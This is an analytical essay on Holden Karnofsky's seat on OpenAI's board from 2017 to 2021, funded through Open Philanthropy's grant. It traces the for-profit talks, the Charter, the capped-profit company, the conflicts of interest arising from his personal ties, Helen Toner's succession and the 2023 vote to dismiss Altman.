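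The accounts also don't separate research that makes AI more capable from research that makes it safer. By March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy, and a general support grant could have paid any of them. The grant's effect therefore depends on what OpenAI would have cut in November 2017 if the money had run out. Sutskever's plan that July listed four things OpenAI needed to build safe AI with the general abilities of a person: the best results each year, more graphics processors, more staff and a hardware advantage over everyone else. Safety research wasn't a separate item. Brockman called for more safety work in January 2018, but a laboratory with the priorities in Sutskever's plan might have cut safety work before its experiments. In that case, the grant protected some of the safety work.

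## What Karnofsky did on the board, 2017 to 2021

Open Philanthropy cared more about the board seat than about anything its money might pay for. Karnofsky held the seat for about four years, during which OpenAI adopted its Charter, created a company, took money from Microsoft and began selling access to its models. There is little public evidence of his part in these events. A little of it is documented in papers from the time or in his own words, some is reported only by other people, and the rest is conjecture from the circumstances.

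### The first months

On 22 May 2017, two months after the announcement, Karnofsky described his work at OpenAI to an audience in New York (transcript in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell NYC Research Event May 22, 2017*, 2017). He said Open Philanthropy had taken a board seat and was spending time with OpenAI, trying to think about "how to get that culture to change". He wanted AI researchers to find safety as interesting and prestigious as the problems they already worked on.

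This is the best documented account of what Karnofsky was trying to do. It also suggests that he already had the seat in May. If so, the registration form that California's attorney general received in August, which didn't name him, was probably out of date.

In the same talk he called OpenAI "basically an industry non-profit", which meant that Open Philanthropy could fund it in a way that it couldn't fund Google's laboratories. That reason for funding OpenAI would largely disappear if it became an ordinary company, and its founders began discussing something close to that within weeks.

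### The for-profit talks of 2017

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. About a week later Brockman outlined a path in which OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit working on research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some later date.

The founders then argued over who would control the for-profit. An ownership table from September, among the exhibits The Verge catalogued, gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and give the other three founders one seat each. He expected the board to grow to at least 12 people, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a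 new corporation to serve as the for-profit, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

Five days later Brockman and Sutskever backed away from the plan, telling Musk it could leave him with absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. In the same message they told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. According to Local News Matters (2026), Zilis testified that the founders had considered many ways to raise money, some of them crazy, and that the four never all agreed on any of them.

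On the afternoon of 22 September, two days after the talks broke down, Zilis spoke to Altman and sent Musk a summary, which is included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman had told her that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but hadn't firmly committed to it. Zilis added that Altman "threw out a $100M figure".

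Musk was therefore reading Zilis's account of Altman's account of Karnofsky. The $100 million figure seems to have come from Altman, and it's unclear from the email whether Karnofsky had mentioned it or Altman was guessing. It would have been more than three times the original grant, and two and a half times everything Open Philanthropy gave to AI work that year. Altman doesn't seem to have counted on it, since he told Zilis in the same conversation that he was sure only of tens of millions in donations.

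Altman had a reason to exaggerate, because Musk had just stopped funding OpenAI and an eager donor would have made the nonprofit look more viable without him. But Musk sat on the board with Karnofsky and could have asked him, so inventing the story would have been risky. Karnofsky's irritation also fits what he had said in May about why he could fund OpenAI at all. He probably did dislike the plan and offer money as a reason to drop it.

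It is harder to tell exactly what bothered Karnofsky. He may have objected to any for-profit, to Musk's control of this one, or to how the founders had handled the matter. The September messages in the archive passed between the four founders and Musk's aides. None went to Karnofsky, although he was presumably on OpenAI's board.

Little evidence suggests that his objection changed the outcome. The talks failed because Musk and the others couldn't agree on control. Karnofsky's offer may have made it easier for Altman to support staying a nonprofit, but that is conjecture, and any effect was brief. On 6 November Brockman wrote in his journal that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit with a stated public purpose. OpenAI published the entry in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to answer Musk's use of it in court.

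The journal also shows why a large donation might not have been enough. Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million, so $100 million would have covered at least two-thirds of them. But it was only 1% of the $10 billion the founders thought they would eventually need. OpenAI received $49.9 million from all donors in 2018, so Open Philanthropy can't have given it anything close to $100 million that year.

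Brockman also noted Musk's complaints about other donors. Musk said "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally", and took this as a measure of how much such people cared. The passage OpenAI published doesn't mention Karnofsky, although his weekly visits were supposed to give the funder a presence at OpenAI.

In the same period Brockman, Altman and Sutskever discussed removing Musk from the board. Brockman testified that they decided against it (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge). Removing him would have taken a majority of the directors, and OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 doesn't list Sutskever as one. Altman and Brockman might therefore have needed a vote from Karnofsky or from Clark, the chief operating officer. Neither Brockman's published notes nor the coverage of his testimony mentions anyone consulting Karnofsky. On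 this evidence the founders made OpenAI's biggest decisions among themselves in 2017 and treated the board as a formality.

### The Charter and a board of four

Musk, too, criticized the board. On 31 January 2018, three weeks before he left the board, he wrote that "the current board situation is very weak" and asked for highly credible new members.

Musk's departure left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky. In late April OpenAI was still arranging for Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, to replace him. So for about two months Karnofsky was the only director who hadn't helped found OpenAI, and he had one vote in four, which was probably the most his vote ever counted for.

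OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, on 9 April 2018, during those two months. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier. It declared that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and made several promises:

- OpenAI would use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and would avoid uses that harmed humanity or unduly concentrated power.
- If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.
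- OpenAI would stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".
- It would cooperate with other institutions, and expected to publish less of its research over time for reasons of safety and security.

Much of this is close to what Karnofsky believed. The promise to stop competing addresses his 2016 worry about racing, and the expectation of publishing less fits Open Philanthropy's doubts about openness. As a director who visited often and had strong views on these subjects, he probably had some say in the text.

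But it is still conjecture that Karnofsky shaped it. Sutskever had favored publishing less since January 2016, before the grant. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI wasn't willing "to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Brockman also wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety, give governments trusted policy advice and try its best to remain a nonprofit. He and Karnofsky probably agreed about much of this from the start. It is less likely that Karnofsky persuaded him of all of it within a year.

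The draft also put only a weak restraint on OpenAI. It left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and shared its values, and to work out the details case by case. A director who wanted to invoke the promise would have had to persuade the others that it applied. The commitment to stay at the cutting edge also gave OpenAI a safety argument for building more capable systems, which the grant's critics feared.

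### The capped-profit company

OpenAI registered its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in Delaware on 19 September 2018 but did not announce it until March 2019. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet on 31 August 2018. According to the court filing, the board considered through 2018 how to attract $10 billion without giving up the mission.

At the trial, lawyers entered the corporate papers into the record through a video deposition of Robert Wu. Lopatto and Field reported that the papers showed the board had approved the 2018 agreement that formed the partnership. The nonprofit contributed assets in exchange for an interest in the company, including whatever was left after investors reached the limits on their returns.

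Karnofsky was therefore a director in the year the board approved the company, but the trial coverage doesn't report how each director voted. He probably supported it, since he stayed on the board afterwards and said in 2025 that he had once been keen on such unusual structures. He could have done so despite being irked in 2017, because the earlier plan would have given Musk initial control, while the new one left control with the nonprofit.

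In the announcement, OpenAI described several safeguards:

- **Control.** The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that its obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.
- **Financial stakes.** Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the company at one time.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts to investors and employees.
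- **The cap.** First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. On an investment of $10 million, anything above $1 billion would go to the nonprofit.

In October 2022, Altman described a stronger board power to Musk, telling him that the structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

Most of these terms have a plausible source among the founders, although they are also the kind a safety-minded outside director like Karnofsky would want. In a call with Musk in September 2017, Sutskever favored "a new entity beholden to the mission", and he and Brockman had insisted that no one person should control AGI. Altman was working on the cap by March 2018. He had 50 times in mind then, and investors ended up with a limit twice as high. It is not clear from the emails who proposed the rule on conflicts. If Karnofsky was responsible for any one of the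 safeguards, I would guess it was that rule, but nobody has reported that he was.

The rule also had a gap because it restricted directors who owned a stake in the company but not those who only worked for it. Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he was inclined to take no equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted". A chief executive without equity could vote on every conflict between investors and the mission, even while trying to raise far more money from those investors. The August 2018 term sheet, also in The Verge's catalogue, may have eased the pressure a little, because it warned investors that they might see no return and should think of their money as a donation.

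### What one vote in eight could block

The board had eight members when OpenAI announced the company. Three were employees: Altman as chief executive, Brockman as chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever as chief scientist. The other five were D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Tasha McCauley and Sue Yoon.

(OpenAI's page now names Zilis instead of Yoon, although a footnote dates the list to 11 March 2019. Yoon is almost certainly correct. She is in the draft that Altman sent to Musk five days earlier and in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019), which repeated the list at the time.)

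The table shows how Karnofsky's position changed, assuming that every eligible director voted and that the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied. The row for conflicts of interest also assumes that three of the eight directors held stakes, the most possible if only a minority did.

| Board | Directors voting | Votes needed to pass a motion | Allies Karnofsky needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
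| 2017, if all five listed directors served together | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| After Musk left in February 2018 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| March 2019, ordinary business | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| March 2019, conflicts of interest | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Karnofsky could never block a motion alone. In early 2018 he could block one if any of the three founders sided with him, but if the founders all agreed, as they seem to have done about raising money from investors, he lost three to one. By March 2019 he had one of eight votes instead of one of four, but he and the other four outsiders, D'Angelo, Hoffman, McCauley and Yoon, could outvote the three employees if all five agreed. He could therefore achieve more by persuading those four than with his own vote.

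The board approved the partnership in 2018, when it may still have had four or five members. If so, most of the outsiders joined after the most important structural decision. Before Karnofsky left, the board had grown again, to nine. OpenAI's website listed him, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, and no longer listed Yoon. On a board of nine, he would have needed four allies to block a motion.

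### Microsoft and GPT-3

Altman was already looking for much more money when OpenAI announced the company. On 6 March 2019 he told Musk that he was discussing "a multi-billion dollar investment", and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. A deal this large would normally go to the board. If the directors treated it as a possible conflict between investors and the mission, those with stakes should have stayed out of the vote, and Karnofsky's vote would have counted for more. How he voted and whether he argued for different terms are not public.

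The contract became public during the trial. According to Lopatto and Field, it is 36 pages long and defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This is nearly the same as the definition in the Charter draft, so by 2019 the Charter's language was in a commercial agreement. Karnofsky may have influenced that agreement indirectly if he helped write the Charter, but both points are conjecture.

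In June 2020, OpenAI launched GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on almost any subject. Training it took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. OpenAI then let developers and institutions use its models through an online service. This was a change from March 2019, when it had said that it could create the most value by working exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products".

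In September 2020 Microsoft got an exclusive license to GPT-3, though OpenAI could still offer the model to everyone else through its own service. Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman told him privately that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed to be the source requiring "the least compromise".

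Karnofsky's view of this is unknown, and he may not have had a vote on the release. The January 2016 bylaws did not include Altman's 2015 idea of requiring the board's consent for dangerous technology. Unless the directors added such a rule later, OpenAI's managers could release a model without the board's approval.

Toner testified that after Karnofsky left the board, OpenAI routinely failed to tell directors about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley, who served with Karnofsky and stayed until 2023, testified to growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the company. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (Piedmont Exedra).

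Both were mainly describing the period around Altman's dismissal, so their testimony doesn't show what Karnofsky was told in 2019 or 2020. If he kept up his weekly visits, he probably knew more than an ordinary director. But he had arranged the visits with OpenAI himself, and neither the bylaws nor the 2019 safeguards gave later directors the same access.

### "Holding space"

Moskovitz gave the fullest description of the seat from the funder's side in the forum discussion about it. He wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time and energy on them. This account is secondhand. Moskovitz wasn't on the board and had funded the grant, but he had talked to Karnofsky before writing.

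His description is believable because it matches what Karnofsky said in May 2017. Both men describe encouragement, but neither mentions a proposal the board adopted, a plan it dropped or a vote that Karnofsky lost. Regularly raising a subject can matter a good deal in a busy organization, where people tend to neglect whatever nobody asks about. It can also make people feel they have dealt with a subject when they have only discussed it.

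Moskovitz added, rightly, that it is hard to establish what difference any director makes. Directors talk in private, and a plan that someone quietly drops after an awkward question leaves little trace. A non-disclosure agreement also reportedly kept Cotra from naming the benefits she knew of.

A lawsuit can get around such restrictions, and Musk v. Altman made much of OpenAI's early history public. *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reports that the court unsealed thousands of pages before the trial, including parts of depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Toner and McCauley. It doesn't name Karnofsky as a witness, though it doesn't claim to name them all. The Verge's catalogue of exhibits mentions him in its entry for Zilis's email and describes him as "a prominent tech executive", which suggests that he wasn't a familiar figure in the case.

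The prominent exhibits and the press coverage of the testimony therefore add almost nothing about his conduct beyond that email. This is only weak evidence that he did little, because neither side in the lawsuit had much reason to bring up a director who asked about safety. The best sources would be the board's minutes and the complete deposition transcripts, particularly for 2018, when the directors were deciding on the company.

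### How much of OpenAI's safety work to credit to the seat

OpenAI did a good deal of safety work while Karnofsky was a director, but that work had started before he arrived. OpenAI reported building a safety team in 2016, and Amodei and Christiano were both working there when Open Philanthropy made the grant.

One of the most influential results came too early for Karnofsky to have had much to do with it. In his May 2017 talk, he described a forthcoming paper in which a person watches two video clips of an AI system's behavior and picks the better one. After many choices, the system learns what the person wants, even if nobody can define the goal precisely. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Karnofsky called it a good paper but "not funded by us".

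His description matches a paper that Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the next month. Laboratories later used the same basic method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper was nearly finished when Karnofsky joined the board, so it shows what OpenAI's researchers could do without him.

OpenAI's culture, which Karnofsky most wanted to change, is harder to judge. Two events suggest that people at OpenAI took safety somewhat seriously by early 2018. In January, Altman spoke to the safety team about the proposed sale of digital tokens, heard "a lot of concerns", and told Musk that getting the staff's agreement was really important. A month later, in a farewell speech to employees, Musk said that his new effort at Tesla would focus on catching up with DeepMind and wouldn't work on safety. Brockman testified that the staff reacted strongly against this.

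Karnofsky had been on the board for less than a year by then. OpenAI had recruited many of these employees by promising AI that would benefit humanity, so they would probably have objected to Musk's remark even without Karnofsky on the board. The token episode is the clearest documented case of OpenAI's leaders taking safety concerns into account in a major decision, and employees raised those concerns.

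By March 2019, OpenAI had organized its staff into three areas, two of which were safety and policy, the two subjects Karnofsky had planned to push. This is the development most consistent with his board seat having had an effect. But OpenAI didn't say how many people worked in each area. Its staff had roughly doubled since mid-2017, so a safety team that only kept pace would have doubled too. Separating his effect from ordinary growth would require at least knowing whether safety's share of the staff and computing rose.

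If Karnofsky helped, it was most plausibly by supporting people who were already at OpenAI. A safety researcher who wants more computing time has a better chance of getting it if a director keeps asking the chief executive how the safety work is going. That support would have been valuable, and it could easily have left no written record. But Amodei and Christiano could make their own case to OpenAI's leaders, so Karnofsky's support mattered only where they couldn't persuade them on their own. To credit the seat with more than that, someone would have to name a hire, project or decision that went differently because of him, and neither he nor Moskovitz has done so publicly.

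## Personal ties, Karnofsky's departure and his successor

Karnofsky already had personal ties to OpenAI when he joined its board. At the end of its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships probably made his work at OpenAI easier for about three years, but they later made it nearly impossible for him to stay.

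### The disclosure

On its face this looks bad, because a foundation was giving $30 million to the employer of its executive director's housemates, one of whom was about to become his brother-in-law. Before making the grant, the foundation had consulted its technical advisers, who included both men. The grant was for general support, so it could also pay their salaries. OpenAI paid Amodei $384,167 in 2018, according to the tax filings on ProPublica.

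Salaries are unlikely to have swayed anyone, since a leading machine-learning researcher could earn as much elsewhere. The more realistic worry is that people think well of their friends' projects. Open Philanthropy's advisers turned out to be right about which laboratories mattered most. Friendship could more easily have biased its belief that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, because people pick up that kind of impression from friends who work at an organization.

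The defense is that Open Philanthropy told readers about the ties, so they could discount its judgment, and that the ties were useful. The foundation counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs in the grant's favor because they would help the organizations talk to each other. This defense has some merit, since a funder with no friends at a laboratory of about 40 people would have had to judge its leaders from publications and a few meetings. Few people worked on AI risk in 2017, and advisers who knew the subject well but had no connection to any laboratory were probably hard to find.

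Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties but didn't explain how it had dealt with them. It didn't report whether Karnofsky had stepped back from any part of the decision, or whether Amodei and Christiano had advised on this grant. It could have put someone else on the board, but it chose Karnofsky, who had unusually close ties to OpenAI's staff. Those ties helped with access but made it harder for him to oversee OpenAI independently.

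The ties became closer after the grant. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017. She joined OpenAI the next year and became its vice president of safety and policy, while her brother became a research director and co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. By 2020, Karnofsky was supposed to oversee work that his wife and brother-in-law managed. This conflict existed before anyone founded a rival company, and critics have given it much less attention.

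Karnofsky has since disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. If OpenAI applied its 2019 conflict-of-interest rule to a spouse's stake, he could not vote on the questions where a director from a charitable foundation would have been most useful. How OpenAI applied the rule to spouses is not public.

### Anthropic

Around the turn of 2021, the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They may have tried to push Altman out first. The blogger Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted a New York Times report that the scientist who went on to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers to try to do this, and that they left after they failed. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the attempt.

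If the report is right, Karnofsky was a director when Amodei, his brother-in-law, asked the board to remove the chief executive. Open Philanthropy had wanted a seat so that it could influence decisions like this one, but Karnofsky was badly placed to do so because any support he gave Amodei would have looked like family loyalty. Nobody has said publicly what he did.

He probably couldn't have won a vote anyway. OpenAI's filing for 2020 lists eight directors, so a majority was five. Three of them, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, later voted to dismiss Altman. Even if all three had already lost confidence in him, which seems unlikely, they and Karnofsky would have been one vote short.

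After Anthropic was founded, Karnofsky had a conflict of interest that occasional recusal could not resolve. As an OpenAI director, he could see the company's plans and owed it loyalty, while his wife was running a company that would compete with it for researchers, computing power and investors. Almost every important decision at an AI laboratory affects its competitors, including what to train, when to release it and whom to ask for money, so a director who withdrew from all of those decisions would have had little left to do.

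OpenAI's board wasn't always so strict about conflicts of interest. D'Angelo stayed on while building Poe, a chat service that partly competed with OpenAI's products. At the 2026 trial, Shivon Zilis testified that she was concerned about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, an energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Karnofsky's conflict was more direct than any of these, and he was right to leave.

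### When he left, and why

OpenAI never announced Karnofsky's departure. The most careful reconstruction is Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay published the day after the board dismissed Altman. Loeber compared archived copies of OpenAI's website and found that Karnofsky's name disappeared from the list of directors between October and November 2021, while Helen Toner's appeared.

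Karnofsky may have resigned some weeks before OpenAI's website removed his name. The site's list was out of date, since forum users noticed that it still included him and left Toner out after OpenAI had announced her appointment on 8 September. The 2021 tax filing lists both of them, but it would do so even if they never served together. The evidence therefore dates his resignation only to fall 2021, or possibly late summer.

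The reason for Karnofsky's departure is clearer than the date. Loeber wrote that Karnofsky cited a potential conflict because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. A forum user also recalled hearing that Karnofsky had given this reason in an informal discussion. No resignation letter is public, but the timing fits this explanation and nobody has offered a serious alternative. In 2023, 80,000 Hours introduced him as someone whose marriage gave him "both conflicts of interest and a front-row seat to recent events".

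The conflict of interest began when Anthropic was founded, so Karnofsky probably remained a director of OpenAI for more than half a year while his wife was building a competitor. He may have withdrawn from sensitive discussions during those months, or stayed only until the board found a replacement, but there is no way to tell without the board's minutes.

### Whose seat it was

The grant's three years ended in about March 2020, but Karnofsky kept his board seat for roughly another year and a half. His staying on doesn't mean that the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy.

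Loeber thought the seat looked permanent and described it as "bought-and-paid-for". A reader disagreed in a reply to his essay, arguing that the deal had covered only three years. Karnofsky might therefore have nominated Toner, the reader said, but he couldn't have forced the board to accept her, and she couldn't pass the seat on either. Another forum commenter said they had contacted Open Philanthropy, which confirmed that it no longer controlled the seat.

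The reader had the stronger argument. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws barred directors from transferring their membership "for value or otherwise". Appointing a successor didn't count as a transfer, but only the directors could elect one. If those rules still applied in 2021, the seat belonged to Karnofsky, rather than Open Philanthropy, for as long as his fellow directors kept electing him. Open Philanthropy may have had an understanding with OpenAI that he would serve for the length of the grant, but after that it was relying on goodwill.

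It is a little unfair to criticize Open Philanthropy for not fighting to keep the seat in 2021, because it had no leverage by then. It was no longer a major donor, its chief executive had ties by marriage to a competitor, and Microsoft had put in far more money.

### How Toner came to join

Toner worked at Open Philanthropy when it made the grant. In May 2017 she recommended that it give $1.5 million to UCLA's law school for work on AI governance. In January 2019 she became director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy had launched with $55 million over five years, nearly twice what it gave OpenAI.

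In OpenAI's announcement, Brockman praised her thinking about the long-term risks of AI, and Altman said her emphasis on safety was critical to OpenAI's efforts. The announcement mentioned her time at Open Philanthropy but not Karnofsky.

Loeber could only infer from their shared employer and the timing that Karnofsky had picked Toner. An Australian newspaper profile published after Altman's dismissal reported that Karnofsky had invited her to replace him on the board. Toner herself hasn't said much about it. In her resignation statement, Toner (2023) wrote only that she had joined in 2021, when it was already clear to her that OpenAI would do big things. The Verge's live coverage of her video testimony in May 2026 deals with ChatGPT, safety testing and Altman's dismissal, but not her recruitment. Karnofsky probably did propose her, but he could not have appointed her, and Altman and Brockman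 evidently welcomed the choice.

Open Philanthropy had no right to a successor on the board, so this outcome was about as good as it could have hoped for. But Toner didn't inherit the access Karnofsky had arranged through weekly visits, which was a serious loss even though the vote had gone to an ally. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time and didn't come to every board meeting in person. He said that in 2023, before the conversation that led to Altman's dismissal, he had dealt with her "not too frequently". OpenAI's lawyer was asking these questions to make the directors look remote, but the answers are believable.

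Toner's background also drew criticism. She and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. A third member of that board worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought it inappropriate for two of OpenAI's six directors to be so "predictably aligned in their voting", and he saw a hint of a corporate conflict in Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic. Besides Karnofsky's marriage, those ties included Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who sat on Anthropic's board for a time.

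The first complaint is weak, because sharing a view about AI risk doesn't by itself give directors a conflict of interest, and a nonprofit whose mission is safe AI would presumably want some directors who hold that view. The second is fairer. Toner had no known stake in Anthropic, but her employer depended on a foundation whose co-chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

### The vote in November 2023

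Reid Hoffman left the board in January 2023, Zilis in March and Will Hurd in July. The remaining directors couldn't agree on replacements. That left Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from the company, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner from outside.

Toner testified that the move against Altman began when Sutskever, who wasn't connected to Open Philanthropy, contacted her with serious concerns. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever told the lawyers that he thought Altman should be dismissed, and that he hadn't sent Altman the memo because Altman would have made the discussions disappear.

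On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. The table shows how much this depended on who held Karnofsky's old seat. It assumes that dismissing Altman required a majority of all the directors, as removing a director did under the 2016 bylaws.

| Karnofsky's old seat | Directors | Votes needed | Votes against Altman | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
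| Toner (what happened) | 6 | 4 | 4 | Dismissed |
| Empty | 5 | 3 | 3 | Dismissed |
| A supporter of Altman | 6 | 4 | 3 | Stays |
| Toner, but Sutskever backs Altman | 6 | 4 | 3 | Stays |

Toner's vote was needed, but the other three could have managed without her if nobody had taken the seat. Its main value that day was that an ally of Altman didn't hold it. Sutskever's vote mattered more, and he had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy. (Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely had even one of the three departed directors stayed. As a matter of votes, one wouldn't have been enough, since four of seven is still a majority. Two would have been.)

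Toner also had a personal reason to act. In a paper published in October 2023, she and two CSET colleagues criticized OpenAI's product launches and praised Anthropic's approach. Altman complained about the paper. In a 2024 interview reported by Fortune (Hetzner 2024), Toner said he had then tried to push her off the board. Sutskever testified that he discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Under the 2016 rules, he, Altman and Brockman would still have needed a fourth vote or her resignation. Toner maintained that the directors acted because they couldn't supervise the company properly, and wrote that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

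### Why it failed

The dismissal lasted five days. The directors gave almost no explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Altman's allies responded to this silence with a campaign to bring him back, according to TIME (2024), and investors, Microsoft and most of the staff joined it. Employees stood to lose much or all of the value of their shares. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, attacked the directors' effective altruism. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner also described pressure from a company lawyer that she considered intimidation.

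The Verge (2026) reported that more than 750 employees threatened to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Murati's name came first on their letter. She later testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board hadn't followed a process people could trust. Sutskever also signed, which ended the board majority that had removed Altman.

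Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. No one on the new board had worked at Open Philanthropy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience, according to Piedmont Exedra.

### The ties in Sutskever's deposition

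Two years later OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, raised the old relationships when she questioned Sutskever for Musk v. Altman. She went through the connections with him: Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky, Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and Daniela and Dario Amodei were both at Anthropic. She then asked about Toner's October 2023 paper, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. Sutskever's lawyer objected throughout that none of this was relevant.

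The implication of the chain, which Eddy didn't spell out, is that Toner's loyalty lay with a competitor. Another part of Sutskever's testimony gives this some support. He said that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the dismissal, with both Amodeis on a call, and that Toner struck him as the most supportive director. He was very unhappy about the idea, and the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled Toner telling executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

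This account is one man's memory of a chaotic weekend, and he had opposed both the merger and, by the end, the dismissal. It also fits a less sinister explanation, since directors whose staff were threatening to quit might well turn to another laboratory with a reputation for caution, and OpenAI's Charter provided for working with such a laboratory in some circumstances.

This chain of personal ties does not explain Altman's dismissal well. Toner had left Open Philanthropy by early 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, more than a year after the vote. The case against Altman came from Sutskever and Murati, who had no reason to help Anthropic. Still, a lawyer could connect an OpenAI director to Anthropic's president in four questions, and each answer was broadly true. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the first of these ties in 2017, when they seemed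 like an advantage.

### A real chance, or a powerless board

The 2023 dismissal can support the conclusion that the seat worked, since safety-minded directors were in place at a critical moment, had the votes, and used them. It can also support the conclusion that the seat could never have worked, because a board can't overrule the staff and investors of a company that valuable.

WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but also that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Open Philanthropy was right, at least legally, that a nonprofit's directors could act against the chief executive.

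Some of the failure was also avoidable. WilmerHale found that the board had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or warning key stakeholders. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He admitted that he had accepted Murati's accounts without checking them with the people involved. Murati shared many of the directors' concerns but still signed the letter, so a slower and better-explained dismissal might have kept her and some of her colleagues on the board's side.

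But the directors would have faced the same financial pressure however well they handled it. McCauley testified that when she joined in 2018, she believed OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". Its investors and employees had agreed in writing that the Charter came before their stakes. That agreement might have stopped them from suing over a loss, but not from leaving. By 2023 OpenAI's researchers had shares to protect and a Microsoft partnership to fall back on, neither of which they had in 2017. They had both because of the capped-profit company, which the board approved while Karnofsky was a director.

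The pessimistic reading is therefore closer to the truth for the OpenAI of 2023, though not for the charity whose board Karnofsky joined. By then four directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep him out without first winning the senior staff's support. That would have required someone who was often in the office and had the researchers' trust, roughly the role Karnofsky had described for himself in 2017.

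Since the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit has owned about 26% of the company, but it can still appoint and remove the company's directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. Christiano, one of the two housemates in the 2017 disclosure, now sits on that committee.
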